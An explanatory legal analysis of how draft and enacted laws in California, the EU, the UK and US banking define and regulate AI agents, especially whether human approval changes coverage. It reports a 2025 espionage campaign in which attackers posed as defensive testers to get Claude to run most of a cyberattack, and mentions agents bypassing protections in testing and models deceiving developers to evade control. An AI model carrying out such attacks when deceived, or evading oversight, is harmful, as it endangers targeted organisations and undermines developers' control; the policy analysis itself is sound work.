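The June text covered "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output is partly random. To be covered, a system had to be able to work towards multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them, and to act, for example by running code, using external tools or making purchases. It also had to be able to leave "the network or shell" of the agent or its user, which seems to mean reaching beyond the computer environment where either of them works.

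Consent appears in the June text only in the description of the first capability, which "may include" changing behavior based on outcomes rather than on the user's instructions or consent. Because "may" makes this optional, the text contains no supervision test, and turning on an approval prompt would not change whether a system is covered.

Developers can set a language model to pick the likeliest next word every time, which removes most of the randomness and might have affected whether the bill covered it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, supported the bill on condition that legislators changed the definition. It objected that agencies would have to establish how stochastic a system was before they could enforce anything. It also objected to requiring all three capabilities, because an agent that could carry out tasks by itself and use outside services would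 not be covered unless it could also leave its network.

Cabaldon then supplied the July text, which the committee adopted. It drops "stochastic" and treats operating outside the system's own environment as one of several examples of acting. A system must be able to pursue multistep or abstract goals by "independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them" and to act in the world. Between these two conditions, the text describes the system as adjusting its behavior based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent".

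The amendment appears to have made an optional feature mandatory. An Appropriations Committee analysis of August 5, reproduced by CalMatters, explains the new definition as a response to concerns about the word "stochastic" and the need for all three capabilities. The analysis does not mention supervision, so the amendment, which was meant to broaden the definition, may have added a supervision test by accident.

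The July text probably covers the coding agent with its prompt on, though a company that wanted to stay outside the definition would have an argument. "Can" comes before the whole phrase, which favors the capability reading, and the agent is covered on that reading. On a configuration reading, the answer depends on what the agent has to do without waiting. The phrase refers to adjusting behavior, and the agent arguably does that before the engineer approves anything, because when a command fails, it reads the error message and drafts a different command. If the agent had to act without waiting, it would not be covered, because it waits before every command.

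An online shopping agent that asks for confirmation only before it pays is an easier case. It searches, compares products and changes its plan without asking anyone.

CAIDP's own proposal requires "multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would leave out every agent that works alone, even though CAIDP criticized the June text for leaving out dangerous systems. A system that meets this requirement can qualify on any one of three grounds. One is planning and executing tasks "with minimal or no human intervention". Another is executing actions or using external tools on behalf of a user. This ground does not mention supervision, so adding an approval prompt would not remove a system that qualifies on it. A coding agent that works alone is not covered, whether or not anyone supervises it, but if it handed its testing to a second agent, the proposal would cover the pair.

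The committee's staff sketched a fourth possible wording. It covers systems of "one or more agents" that can "autonomously or semi-autonomously" divide up tasks, adjust when circumstances change, and choose, direct or carry out actions in pursuit of complex objectives. The staff started from the OECD's descriptions of AI agents and agentic AI, but left out the reference to minimal supervision and the requirement for several agents. "Semi-autonomously" fits an agent that makes its own plan and waits for approval, so this wording covers the coding agent on either reading of "can". However, it is unclear which simpler systems the wording excludes, because it does not define "agent", and a chatbot that guides someone through a tax return arguably selects actions to achieve a complex objective.

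### Four systems compared

Whether a definition wrongly includes or excludes a system depends on the purpose of the rule that uses it. The table below is based on a rule meant for systems that can make hard-to-undo changes outside themselves. The coding agent can delete data and the shopping agent can spend money, so the rule should cover both. It need not cover a monitor that reads new legislation and posts summaries, or a chatbot that only produces text. Each system is a single agent or chatbot built on a language model, and the monitor plans its own searches.

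| System | June text | July text | CAIDP proposal | Staff wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with production access, where a person approves every command | Covered | Unclear, probably covered | Missed case | Covered |
| Shopping agent that confirms before payment | Covered | Probably covered | Missed case | Covered |
| Read-only monitor that nobody supervises | Needless inclusion | Needless inclusion | Rightly left out | Needless inclusion |
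| Chatbot without tools | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Unclear |

Both clear misses result from the number of agents, not supervision. By comparison, the formula "G and A and not R" would miss the coding agent and would include the monitor if using a search tool counts as acting. A rule about irreversible changes should instead cover the coding agent and exclude the monitor.

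Three of the wordings include the monitor because it uses external tools, and none of them requires that a system be able to change anything. This does little harm in an inventory, where listing a system takes little effort and the legislature may want to know what the monitor reads. A law that required expensive safeguards would need a further condition.

The uncertainty in the July text could also have affected which systems state agencies listed in the inventory. An agency's coding agent would not normally count as a high-risk automated decision system, a category for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as housing, jobs and credit. The agency would have had to list it only if it was agentic AI. On a configuration reading, an agency that put the agent behind an approval prompt could have left it off the list. On the capability reading, the agency would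 have listed the agent and reported the prompt as a safeguard, since the inventory must describe any measures that reduce a system's risks.

### The July text's exclusion clause

The July text also excludes a system that meets two conditions. The system "only responds" to what its user directly asks or tells it to do, and it "lacks network egress or shell access". Network egress is the ability to send data out of the system's own network, and shell access is the ability to run commands on a computer's operating system.

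The coding agent fails the second condition because it has a shell, so the exclusion would not apply even if its vendor argued that the agent does only what the engineer asks and approves. An approval prompt is therefore not enough to qualify an agent for the exclusion.

A system that fails to qualify for an exclusion is not automatically covered by the definition. The coding agent still has to meet the main clause, including the phrase about waiting for consent. The exclusion is some help in interpreting that phrase. If waiting for the user alone kept a system out of the main clause, the exclusion would have nothing to exclude. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so they might conclude that some systems that wait for instructions do meet the main clause. This argument is not conclusive, because drafters sometimes add an exclusion only to reassure people.

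One small change between the versions points in the other direction. The June version excluded a system that "can respond only to" direct prompts, while the July version excludes one that "only responds" to them. An agent that could start work on a schedule would not meet the June condition, but it might meet the July one if nobody had set a schedule. The main clause still contains "can", but the exclusion now depends more on how people run the system.

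The exclusion could also remove a system that is both powerful and unsupervised. A hospital might run an agent inside its own network that edits patient files when staff ask it to. The agent has no shell and cannot send data outside the network. It could overwrite thousands of files after one careless request, with nobody checking the changes, and still meet both conditions for exclusion. CAIDP had already criticized the June text's network criterion as technically underinclusive, and the exclusion kept a version of that criterion.

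The phrase "lacks network egress or shell access" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that a system has neither, but a company could argue that lacking one is enough. By default, Codex has no network access but can run commands in its sandbox, so it would meet the second condition under that reading. The main clause also seems to be missing a word. In the July 2 text on GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), another tracking page, the last example of acting in the world is "operating outside its own", with no noun after it.

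### The case for a simple and broad definition

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged the June text "neither simple nor broad". They wanted it to be simple because companies' obligations and liability can depend on whether a law covers them, and businesses, consumers, agencies and courts should be able to tell without working through technical questions about a system's design.

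They gave three reasons for defining the term broadly. A general term has to work in many later laws, and a narrow one could leave out a system that raises the same concerns but has a different architecture. Definitions based on the technical features of current systems may also become obsolete. Finally, it is easier for legislators to narrow a broad term for a particular law, for example by defining "covered AI system", than to expand a narrow term that other statutes already use.

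If the general definition of an AI agent covers systems with and without human review, legislators who want a law only for unsupervised agents can add that condition, and others can debate it openly. If the condition is part of the general definition, it applies in every law that uses the term, including laws on stolen credentials or data breaches, where an engineer's approval may make little difference. The disadvantage of the broad definition is that legislators may copy it without narrowing it, and then a harmless monitoring agent is subject to the same requirements as an agent that can delete databases.

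Cabaldon put more weight on distinguishing between kinds of AI. In his statement for the bill, he described agents as increasingly able to "operate without waiting for direct human instruction", and argued that without such distinctions the legislature could regulate some tools too much and others too little. On this reasoning, the phrase about consent is meant to separate agents from chatbots that answer one prompt at a time, but requiring that a system be able to act in the world already largely separates them.

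By the staff's own standard, the July text is broader than the June text but only partly simpler. A company no longer has to decide whether its product is stochastic, but it must decide whether an agent that revises its own plan and then asks permission is "waiting".

### What happened to SB 1106

The bill failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The privacy committee had approved it by 12 votes to 0 on July 1, and on August 5 the Appropriations Committee placed it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee decides on together at one hearing. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records the outcome as "Hold in committee".

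That hearing was the last chance for a bill to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended, according to the *Legislative Update* (2026) from CSAC, which represents California's counties. The California State Senate's calendar (2026) barred ordinary committee meetings from August 17 and set August 31 as the last day to pass bills. *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026), from RCRC, an association of rural counties, reported that both houses adjourned on September 1 and would take no more action in the regular session. The session formally ended on November 30. Two days after the hearing, GovBuddy still described the bill as "before the second chamber", which was only technically true.

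The committee gave no reason in its published results for holding the bill. In its earlier analysis, it estimated the main cost at $350,000 a year, for a contractor to advise the Office of Emergency Services, and questioned whether the office needed a permanent contract. No organization had registered opposition. The committees held about a quarter of the 854 bills on their suspense files, and CSAC notes that many people regard the process as a way for the legislature to set priorities. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of what legislators thought about any of the definitions.

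The Senate's 39 to 0 vote is no better evidence of support, because the full Senate never voted on a definition of agents. The vote took place on May 19, when the bill was still about data brokers, and FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) lists the vote under the old title.

A legislator who wants such a definition in California law will have to introduce a new bill in the session that opens on December 7, 2026. The state's current definition of "artificial intelligence" covers systems that vary in their level of autonomy, so the coding agent falls under it whether its approval prompt is on or off.

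## The rules that still apply to a supervised agent

A company can keep an agent outside a definition of "agentic AI" and still have legal duties because of what the agent does. Calling such an agent "ungoverned" could mean that no rule applies to it, or that the only relevant law is liability, so a court can order compensation after harm but nobody has to take precautions beforehand. It could also mean that the company has general duties, such as keeping personal data secure, but no duties that legislators wrote for agents.

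Suppose an engineer approves a command from the coding agent with production credentials, and the command deletes more than it should. If it deletes the company's own test results, almost no rule applies. If it deletes machine readings that belong to a business customer, the customer can sue, most likely for breach of contract. If it deletes customers' names and addresses, the company has a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the deletion was accidental. The company normally has 72 hours after discovering the loss to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The GDPR has no exception for deletions that an employee approved.

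By comparison, a recruitment agent reads job applications, ranks the applicants and drafts rejection emails, and a recruiter approves each email before it goes out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* maps both kinds of agent to the laws they trigger. It concludes that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Internal design matters much less, because most agents are built alike, as language models that call tools.

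| Source of duties | Recruitment agent | Coding agent | Effect of human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2, 2027 | Normally do not apply | None for an agent that ranks people |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Apply if it chats with applicants | Apply to its provider | None |
| GDPR | Applies | Applies if it handles personal data | Can take a decision outside Article 22, on fully automated decisions, but leaves the other duties in place |
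| EU Cyber Resilience Act, on the security of digital products | Not normally relevant to the employer | Applies if its code goes into such products | None |
| Anti-discrimination law | Applies | Not normally relevant | None |
| Liability for harm | Applies | Applies | May change who pays |

### Coverage under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers both agents because its definition of an "AI system" allows for varying levels of autonomy. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act. They describe agents as having "only limited human oversight", but they use that phrase to identify their subject, not to determine which systems the Act covers.

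Most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk AI systems, though it also asks companies to support AI literacy among the staff who operate any AI system. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III. These areas include recruitment tasks such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Writing code is not a listed area, but an agent used as a safety component in an electricity grid could qualify as high-risk.

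The recruitment agent is therefore high-risk and the coding agent normally is not, even though the coding agent can destroy a company's data in seconds. The Act's drafters can defend this distinction because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company can protect its own database more easily than a rejected applicant can find out why an agent ranked them 300th. Anyone who wants the Act to do more about powerful coding agents disagrees with its list of uses, since removing the approval prompt would not make the coding agent high-risk.

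Relying on intended use also creates uncertainty, because many agents are general-purpose tools and the provider may not know what customers will do with them. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that systems with significant effects could escape the core obligations if authorities accept a provider's description. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make it harder to escape them this way. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, if a vendor marketed its coding agent as an all-round office assistant and listed sorting CVs as an example use, the system would probably be high-risk.

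An employer might also repurpose the coding agent, without the vendor's involvement, to rank applicants. The employer then becomes the system's provider under the Act, with a provider's duties. The original vendor must help with technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Council approved on June 29, 2026. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues name late technical standards as a key reason for the delay. Until December 2027, an EU employer that uses the recruitment agent has to rely on the GDPR, employment law and anti-discrimination law to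 know its obligations. The delay affects supervised and unsupervised agents equally.

### Preparatory tasks under Article 6(3)

Human involvement can matter to whether a system in one of the Annex III areas counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

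- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give file handling, indexing and translation as examples of preparatory tasks. An agent that only translated applications and filed them by vacancy could therefore be exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

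The recruitment agent is high-risk even if a recruiter approves every rejection, because it profiles applicants. Article 6(3) has an exemption for preparatory work, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work, which the agent does when it ranks applicants on their suitability for a job.

The argument would be weak even without this exception. If the agent puts 20 of 400 applicants at the top of a list and the recruiter reads only those 20 files carefully, the ranking has influenced the outcome for the other 380. Article 6(3) tests what the system contributes to a decision, and an approval step at the end may not change that.

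Of the exemption's conditions, the one about patterns in earlier decisions is the closest to a supervision test. It covers only systems that examine decisions people have already made, and proper human review can help keep those systems out of the high-risk category. A tool that flags unusual grades after a teacher has finished marking might qualify, provided the teacher properly reviews anything it flags. The tool would still be an AI system, and the GDPR would still apply to the pupils' data.

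### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses the system), or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

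These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. An approval prompt may also not be enough to satisfy it. If the recruiter sees only an email and a "send" button, they can stop the email but cannot judge whether the ranking behind it was sound. A provider would also have to show information such as the qualifications the agent counted and any it failed to find.

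Deployers have lighter duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, and suspend its use when certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers do not have to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. On that reading, an employer could buy a recruitment agent with good controls and leave most of them switched off, as long as it assigned a competent person to oversee the agent.

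A regulator could dispute this. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to use the system as those instructions direct. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this general duty too unclear to cover complex oversight arrangements. Regulators and courts will have to settle the point once the duties apply. The answer matters a great deal for supervised agents because the deployer decides how much time and information the reviewer gets.

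Some of the controls assumed in Article 14 are also harder to apply to agents. People may be unable to follow an agent that works very fast or delegates tasks to other agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and an agent may meet situations that nobody planned for. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. For example, the recruitment agent's stop button cannot recall rejection emails already sent, although the recruiter could have held them back.

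A further difficulty is that many providers build agents on another company's model. These providers need detailed information about how the model behaves to help users interpret outputs and detect failures, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough of it. A recruiter's approval does not make up for the missing information, since the recruiter usually knows even less about the model than the provider does.

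The Act will also require employers to tell applicants when they are using a high-risk system, and applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that significantly affects them. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the agent, but most private employers need not. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these assessments happen once or periodically, while an agent's behavior may change in between.

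Such changes could also keep some agents off the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behavior drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The draft European standard on risk management, which would give providers a way to show compliance, requires them to consider how autonomous a system is. Under that standard, approval by a recruiter would affect the risk assessment, but the provider would still have to carry one out.

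### Liability and the "AI did it" defense

California has taken a different approach with AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It uses the state's broad definition of AI, so it applies whether or not the system is an agent. It does not require anyone to keep logs, test systems or report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do impose such duties before any harm occurs, but only on developers of the most advanced models.

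Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, because the law does not create a new right to sue. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else.

If a coding agent wiped a customer's data while running alone, neither its vendor nor the company using it could rely on the agent's autonomy as a defense. If an engineer at that company had approved the command, the vendor could instead argue that the engineer was at fault, and a court might make the company pay a larger share of the damages. An approval prompt can therefore protect the vendor at the company's expense, particularly if it displays a technical command without explaining what the command will delete.

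Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for AI model developers. AB 316 removes one of their defenses, but a claimant must still connect the harm to something the developer did wrong, even though another company may have built the agent and a third may have given it credentials.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers can be liable for defects even if they were not negligent. But only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for the loss of data they used professionally. A business that lost its production database would still have to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor, which may cap what it can recover.

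### Software and the law of agency

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, the law professor Deborah DeMott argues that autonomy does not make software a legal agent or a legal actor in its own right. DeMott led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law.

In common law, agency is a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal duties such as loyalty. A program is not a person and cannot consent or owe duties, however little supervision it has. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction unexpectedly.

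This legal definition requires the principal to have a right to control the agent, so a human agent who accepts instructions and supervision is still an agent. Some definitions of AI agents instead require human oversight to be missing. Lawyers and engineers who discuss whether a supervised program is "really" an agent may therefore be asking different questions.

DeMott's position makes it harder for companies to blame their software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

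However, a company that supplies software can be a legal agent. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to proceed with discrimination claims against Workday, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of employers that used its screening tools. The decision came at an early stage and did not find Workday liable. But on the same theory, the vendor of a recruitment agent might face claims under ordinary discrimination law, even without a statute on AI agents.

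American contract law can exclude supervised agents from its definition of an "electronic agent" without doing harm, because the rule exists to deal with missing human consent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts, at least in part, "without review or action by an individual". The Act makes clear that such programs can form binding contracts even if no person reviewed the terms. A shopping agent whose user reads and approves every purchase might not meet this definition, but the user would still be bound, because approving the purchase is itself consent.

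### The UK regulators' joint statement

The UK has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's, and its regulators apply existing law to agents. On October 30, 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. The members are the data protection authority (ICO), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the competition authority (CMA) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). According to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them.

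Several of these frameworks can apply to one agent. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) recounts an example from an earlier DRCF paper, in which a retail assistant raises concerns for all four regulators. Those concerns would remain even if the shopper confirmed each payment. For instance, the assistant would still process the shopper's data and could still mislead the shopper about a product.

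The joint statement is about agents that act for individuals, so neither the recruitment agent nor the coding agent is its main subject. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, made a broader point on October 8 when he said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems during testing. It had not found anyone in breach.

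The ICO also acknowledged difficulties in applying data protection law to how developers train the underlying models. It opened a six-week call for evidence on agentic AI, which will inform guidance and a statutory code. In March, the CMA published guidance for businesses that deploy agents. The DRCF's letter to ministers (2026), published on November 16, describes what its four regulators expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. A week later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The UK is thus adding agent-specific guidance to general duties that already apply.

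### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

American bank regulators have done the reverse by excluding systems called "agentic" from the scope of a document. The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, on April 17, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance advises banks on managing the risk of relying on flawed or misused quantitative models, such as those that predict whether borrowers will repay.

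A footnote to the definition of "model" excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the appropriate controls for any tools the guidance does not cover. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

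The footnote does not mention human oversight or define "agentic". If a bank used the recruitment agent, the agent would be out of scope whether or not a recruiter approved its emails. A supervision-based definition of "agentic" could have the perverse effect of bringing closely supervised agents back within the guidance, because they would no longer count as agentic, while leaving unsupervised ones out. This would rarely matter in practice, because most current agents use language models and the footnote also excludes generative AI.

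The exclusion also matters less for some agents than for others. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. The coding agent produces software, so it would probably not be a model even without the footnote. The recruitment agent could be one if it gave each applicant a numerical score. In that case, the exclusion would remove recommended practices including validation before first use, comparison of predictions with actual results, continued monitoring and critical review by independent experts.

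These practices were never binding. The guidance states that it sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. Regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Lawyers and commentators have warned banks against reading too much into the footnote. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises that generative and agentic tools are still subject to the general risk management expectations for banks. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that regulators left these tools out because the technology was changing too quickly for a fixed framework. That reasonably explains the lack of detailed rules, but it does not justify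 delaying basic practices such as testing and independent review.

The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), which accompanied the guidance, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations.

On November 4, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", a term it adopted from an executive order and uses for AI generally. According to a footnote, the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers the others. It therefore fills part of the gap for banks the OCC supervises. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no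 new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, but it does indicate what examiners may ask about.

Human oversight is one of several factors in this framework. A bank may classify an agent's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. The agent's permissions and whether the bank can reverse its actions also matter. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. If an employee had to approve each transaction, the bank could give the agent a lower risk rating, but an examiner could still ask how much money it can move and whether the bank could get that money back.

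## Frontier AI laws that count missing supervision as part of the harm

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Adding an approval prompt does not exempt a model from these laws, but most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", and part of that definition applies only if nobody meaningfully supervised what the model did.

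### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. At least 51 people must be killed or seriously injured, or property losses must exceed $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

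| What the model does | Does human supervision matter? |
|---|---|
| Gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | Yes. It counts only if there was "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | There is no separate condition, but evading control usually means escaping supervision |

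Under these laws, the risk of a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful supervision, while the risk of it helping someone build a chemical weapon counts even if that person reads and approves every answer.

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* have the same three parts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

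Summaries often shorten the phrase about supervision. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mentions only oversight, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) mentions only intervention. The full wording requires oversight, intervention and supervision to all be missing, which makes it harder to satisfy. If an operator approves nothing in advance but watches the model and can stop it, the operator has arguably supervised it, so the model's conduct might not count.

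Missing supervision is also never enough by itself. If the coding agent with production credentials ran unattended and wiped a customer database by mistake, that would not be theft. It would probably not be a cyberattack either, although neither California nor New York defines that term. The loss would also have to exceed $1 billion to count.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hard-to-classify case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as a cybersecurity firm's defensive tests. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*,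 a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

None of the three laws was in force at the time. If they had been, and if the model was large enough to be a frontier model, the weapons provision would clearly not have applied, and the provision on evading control probably would not have either. "Evading" more naturally describes something the model does itself, whereas here the group deceived Claude, and Claude then did what the group wanted. Someone could argue that the model escaped its developer's control because Anthropic's safeguards failed, but then every user who tricked a model into breaking its rules would have caused an evasion.

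The provision on unsupervised conduct is harder to apply. Because the campaign was a cyberattack, the outcome depends on how much the people contributed, which could be measured by their share of the work or by their control over the important steps. They did little of the work, but they may have had a great deal of control, particularly if they decided which organizations to attack or when to move from scouting a target to breaking in.

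The second measure fits the wording better because the statute refers to oversight and supervision, not to who performed the tasks. A manager who leaves 85% of a project to the staff can still be supervising it. Minimal human involvement can also be meaningful. The campaign therefore probably had too much human direction to meet this condition, although a court could disagree.

Even an unsupervised attack would have needed to cause enough harm to count under SB 53. Nothing reported about the campaign suggests mass casualties or losses above $1 billion. Stolen information might count towards the total, because SB 53 covers intangible property, but the loss must also come from a "single incident", and it is unclear whether 30 attempted intrusions are one incident or 30. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from July of that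 year, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording fits a campaign more easily.

### What developers must assess, publish and report

Suppose a later attack of the same kind caused $2 billion in damage. If the model had run unattended, the damage would be harm from a catastrophic risk, and therefore a "critical safety incident". The developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovery in California, and in New York within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that such an incident had occurred. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.

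The developer would probably not have to report the same attack under these laws if a criminal had directed each stage of it. In California and New York, the other kinds of critical safety incident include stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and loss of control, but both count only if someone dies or is injured. They also include a model deceiving its developer to defeat its controls. None of these covers a person who destroys property using a model that follows instructions. The victims might still have to report a data breach, and prosecutors could charge the attacker.

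The developer may also struggle to find out whether anyone was supervising the model. It can see the messages that users send, but not what happens between them. Its logs might look the same whether an operator types "continue" after reading the model's results, which is supervision to some degree, or a script sends that word every ten minutes, which is not. New York's deadline starts once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief, so a developer that is unsure about supervision has a reason to wait.

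Supervision matters less for the duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk and how they use outside evaluators. This duty starts in Illinois on January 1, 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In California and New York, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

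These assessments cover what could happen. A developer therefore has a catastrophic risk to assess if its model could carry out a devastating cyberattack alone and it is foreseeable that someone will let it, even if most attackers would supervise the model closely. The espionage campaign is relevant evidence whether or not it would have met the definition, because a model that can do 80 to 90% of an operation may soon be able to do the rest. Mandatory approval prompts could count as a way to reduce the risk, but the developer would still have to assess it.

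The gap is larger for a model that makes skilled attackers much more effective but cannot run an attack alone. Developers may choose to cover that risk anyway. The July staff analysis quotes Google's threshold for a model that could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", and that threshold does not depend on supervision. California can penalize a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is less clear that the state could enforce commitments on human-directed attacks, because the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

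The definition also affects whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report that their employer's activities create a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An employee who warned that criminals could use a model as a closely supervised hacking assistant might not qualify on that ground. The employee could still be protected for reporting a violation of SB 53, or under California's general whistleblower law.

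### How the condition came to cover cyberattacks

Earlier bills treated cyberattacks more broadly:

| Text | Cyberattacks | Other serious crimes by a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, June 2024 | Attacks on critical infrastructure, supervised or not | Only if the model acts "autonomously" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | No separate provision | Only with "no meaningful human intervention" |
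| California's SB 53, July 2025 | "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack", supervised or not | Only with "limited human intervention" |
| The three laws as enacted | Only with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | The same condition |

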